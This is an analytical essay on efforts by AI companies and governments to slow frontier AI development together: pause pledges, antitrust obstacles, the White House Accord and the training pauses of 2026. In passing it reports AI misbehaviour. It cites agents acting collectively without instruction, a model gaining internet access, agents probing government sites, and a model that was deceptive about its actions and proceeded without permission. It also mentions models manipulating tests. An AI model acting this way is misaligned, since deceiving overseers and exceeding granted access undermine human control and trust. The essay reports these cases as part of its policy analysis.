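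But a cheater's gain depends on how long its advantage lasts. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model, breaking an agreement would bring only a brief lead and restart the race. If AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a permanent one, the gain could exceed any penalty. The length of the agreement matters too. A company might accept a delay of some months, as the biologists did in 1974, if its competitors had to wait as well, but an open-ended halt would require it to give up much more.

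### Is a pact without trust enough?

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. Wagman wants them to agree in advance on warning signs rather than on a general limit on the speed of AI development. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or a sharp rise in its biological or hacking abilities. If they appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying.

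The Coe and Vaynman model supports her on that last point, since a deal can survive some undetected cheating. Her plan also requires little of people who think the danger is remote, because they would expect the warning signs never to appear. But the signs have to be clear, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests that groups cooperate badly when they can't tell where the danger begins. One of her signs is that models become better at manipulating tests, which would make several other signs harder to measure. Scher and colleagues would set conservative limits now, because researchers can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will emerge.

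The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to stop sooner. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds to Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The group's median estimates, which carry wide uncertainty, are that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary.

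Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were still determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are great. He also believes companies can build it safely.

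An American pause of a few months would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would be giving something up. It could also use up most of the American lead before the two countries had agreed on anything, and China may carry on regardless, as the United States did when Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing in 1985. The plan makes most sense for someone who thinks that the danger is very high and that China would probably respond, while someone who doubts either will prefer a smaller first step.

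Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they still want the government to pay for verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could use it later. They also want to extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. These aims may conflict, because trying to extend the lead could convince Beijing that the United States wants dominance and would use any agreement to keep it.

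Robert Trager of Oxford, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes an international body, like the ones that oversee global finance, to set safety standards. It would not stop a country determined to race, but it could get officials and engineers from rival countries used to measuring the same risks in the same way. They would have to do that before they could agree on Wagman's warning signs or the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

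## Have AI developers and governments managed to slow down together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company, xAI, that month. No company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds this unsurprising because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

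Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic would have had to pause, gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, competition was only part of the reason the letter failed.

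Governments settled for promises from AI companies. In July 2023 leading companies promised the White House to test their models for dangers before releasing them. That fall the UK government advised companies to decide in advance which risks would be too great, and to be ready to pause if they lacked the safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such plans, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits in their plans.

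Each company set its own limits and decided whether it had reached them. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported that it was making progress on its promises, but a company's report on its own promises is weak evidence. Anthropic welcomed the promises but wanted governments to enforce openness about the plans.

At least one of these plans seems to have mattered later. In December 2023 OpenAI published a framework for judging risks, and it has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the level it calls critical. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level in hacking ability. It paused some of its training, partly because of this evidence and partly because of a serious security incident the month before.

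### An offer to slow down if rivals did

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

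That is how a developer would talk in an assurance game. It is also an easy promise to make, because it requires nothing until rivals act. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement about competitive pressure, followed on July 28. More than 1,200 people signed it within a day. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) put the number at over 1,300 by August 4. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had helped shape the wording.

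The signers asked for the means to slow down and did not ask any company to use them yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". The Decoder observed that the signers also disagreed with each other. The limited request probably made the statement easier to sign, because an engineer who wanted to stop next week and one who thought stopping would never be necessary could both support it.

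Amodei went further on September 12. He wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a recent incident at OpenAI had shown how a large group of AI agents could act together in ways nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

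His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would let in embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed to letting in embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

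Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because customers won't buy a dangerous product. His argument works for a chatbot that embarrasses its user, but less well for dangers that fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

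By mid-September, the leaders of four competitors had said publicly that they would like to slow down together, which is more than the 2023 letter achieved. However, only Anthropic had promised to do anything that didn't depend on the others, and it had promised to let evaluators watch, not to slow down.

### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, which let all the rivals charge more. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop and sell new products.

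Safety might not be a defense under antitrust law. An association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results.

A company that pauses alone faces little antitrust risk. But the features that would make a joint pause trustworthy, such as firm commitments, notice to rivals, inspections and penalties, would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Antitrust law therefore discourages developers from making the reliable promises that would make it easier for them to hold back.

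Amodei expected this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers get. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies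 knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private deals between companies govern its safety. He and Amodei both think AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whom to trust with it.

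The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and move the plaintiffs' claims to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both attempts (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, a federal judge in California had refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that they lost anything, because so many new models came out after the supposed agreement.

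Antitrust officials don't like the idea of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks they want barriers to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and technology, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Beyond competitors and the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

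These critics are right that companies often use regulation to hold back rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI have a great deal to protect. But rules that serve a company's interests can still be needed. DuPont stood to profit from the treaty that phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. A better test is whether a rule binds the companies that proposed it at least as tightly as it binds newcomers. A limit on the most capable models would pass this test, unlike a license that every startup had to buy.

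Several current and former officials also doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the government stated that sharing technical information about hacking threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the speed of development or the dates of releases, so the legality of such agreements remains doubtful.

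David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and that existing doctrine protects it. Joint standards can also limit progress if companies agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

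Congress could solve most of this by requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, because obeying a law wouldn't be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What governments agreed to

President Trump rejected calls for regulation and said he would set up an AI task force and appoint an AI "czar", according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). About a week later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. If so, he may not see a collective action problem, and reassurance about China wouldn't be enough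 to change his mind.

On September 29 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The American Presidency Project, an online archive, has the official text. Each company promised four layers of control:

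- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that it has no legal force and adds no regulatory requirements. The signers agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time, according to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is also no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

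Critics such as David Karpf objected to letting AI companies police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In that respect it is weaker than the 2024 Seoul promise, in which companies agreed to stop if they couldn't make a model safe enough. Outside audits and board committees could still be useful, particularly if Congress later made them compulsory. Meta also signed, although Zuckerberg had not endorsed Amodei's plan.

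The United States and China have made some progress on AI, but they have not agreed to slow down. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. A White House fact sheet describes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to give anything up.

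The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Governments can more easily deny a spoken commitment later, which makes it harder for them to hold each other to it.

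China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook." He wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. He wants both because a bigger American lead leaves more room for caution. But to Beijing, the plan can look like an offer to slow down only if China stays behind.

### What the companies held back

Stopping a training run is better evidence of what a company is willing to do than a statement in favor of slowing down, because stopping costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026.

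In August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

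OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Around the end of the pause, it also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents both steps as examples of pacing and says the company's new safety requirements slow down releases.

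Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, also after security incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In a larger delay, which Amodei announced on November 30, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

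Amodei also said that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt from the wait. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

The table sets each of these steps beside the same company's next big release.

| Step | How long | Next major release |
|---|---|---|
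| **OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning** | Two weeks, by mid-August | GPT-6 Astra, September |
| **Anthropic pauses some training** | Several weeks in the summer | Claude Opus 5.5, September 22 |
| **OpenAI pauses its most capable models** | September 20 to October 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November |
| **OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra** | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November |
| **Anthropic postpones pretraining** | At least six weeks from November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9 |

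Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. But releases are a poor measure of a delay in pretraining, because a delay would only affect models that come out months later.

The speed of research is a better measure, and it rose. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

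OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress has accelerated. In November it published the history of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company tested the models on its private code.

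The pauses are small compared with this acceleration. A company that works twice as fast as it did last year but loses six full weeks would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress, because its remaining 46 weeks equal 92 weeks at the old speed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay, so the real loss would be less than six weeks.

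The delay looks much bigger when compared with the gaps between competitors. Amodei says only a few months usually separate the American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If the delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. This is why he can call the delay substantial while his critics call it trivial.

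### Did the pauses really happen?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and outsiders may not see it begin. Anthropic also decides when the model is safe enough to continue. Tech Trenches makes this complaint and extends it to the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research and which it has to postpone.

The same post contains some of the best evidence for the delay. On October 26, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in a legal filing that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in the filing could bring lawsuits, so the author believes that Anthropic did postpone something. He points out that the company first described the delay to investors as a risk and, once the shares were on the market, described it to everyone else as leadership on safety, though both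 descriptions can be true.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, which makes it hard to argue that investors punish any company that slows down. The rise doesn't prove the opposite, because index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the essay, and investors had already had a month to read about the delay in the filing.

Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. If they had access to the training schedule, they could confirm a delay that outsiders now have to take on trust, and they could report whether staff followed the 14-day rule. Anthropic would still decide when to go ahead.

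OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check, because the model never came out, but it may not have been much of a sacrifice. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Zuckerberg's argument about customers predicts this, so the cancellation may be better evidence of quality control than of restraint.

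Zvi Mowshowitz, who had earlier argued that competition usually leaves some slack, saw the canceled release as a chance for Anthropic to reciprocate. Claude Opus 5.5 was then ahead, so he suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic had not promised to do this, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, shortly before OpenAI had a new flagship. Anthropic did postpone pretraining that fall, but it cited security and alignment as its reasons, not reciprocity.

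### The proposals of November 30

In his second essay, Amodei calls for a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a ban on training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities until safety catches up. He thinks voluntary measures won't reach every company. Asking for a law also avoids much of the antitrust problem he ran into in his first essay.

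A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a well-behaved system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew.

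OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay under the limit and still build a much more capable model, unless other tests revealed this. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits.

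The two proposals overlap enough for the companies to support the same law, if Congress wanted to pass one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to start a joint standards body by early 2027. The body might settle how to measure capabilities, but it will also face the antitrust question if its standards limit the speed of development.

Some critics think all this is far too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would forbid frontier training altogether, and people who share the institute's view think a six-week delay changes nothing important. Mowshowitz agrees with parts of Amodei's legal proposals, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set a good example on the way, and that the example is "woefully inadequate".

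Others fear that even Amodei's law would go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Trump and Bessent worry that any slowdown would help China. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. His answer is more convincing for a delay of weeks than for a delay of years, and it depends on the chip restrictions that make China doubt American motives.

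### How well did structure predict what happened?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow its AI developers down, and the developers have made no binding agreement. Because of China, Trump refused to slow development. Promises came easily when they depended on other people or carried no penalties. Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models and their research sped up. Anyone who explained the race by its structure in early 2026 could have predicted much of this.

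The prediction that no developer would hold back alone failed. In both payoff tables used earlier, a developer gets its worst result by pacing while a rival races, yet OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times between them. OpenAI said in November that its pause hurt it competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

A defender of the structural explanation can answer that the payoffs had changed. After the summer's incidents, training a badly controlled model could bring lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation, so a short pause was in the company's own interest. That is probably the best explanation of OpenAI's pauses. But if one accident can change the payoffs within weeks, they are much less fixed than the fatalist's argument requires. Anthropic's postponement is harder to explain this way because, by Amodei's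 account, no incident caused it. Still, a company about to spend a fortune on a model has selfish reasons to protect it from thieves.

Competitive position doesn't explain very well who held back, either. Google and Meta have more room to slow down, yet the best-known pauses came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Recent incidents at both companies may explain the difference, and their leaders' beliefs may explain some of it too. A few months of behavior by a handful of companies isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

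Nobody yet knows what a developer would do if it were confident that its rivals had slowed. Embedded evaluators could eventually provide that confidence. METR's review of Anthropic is the closest example so far, but rivals learned from it that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, and the developers had no agreement for METR to check.
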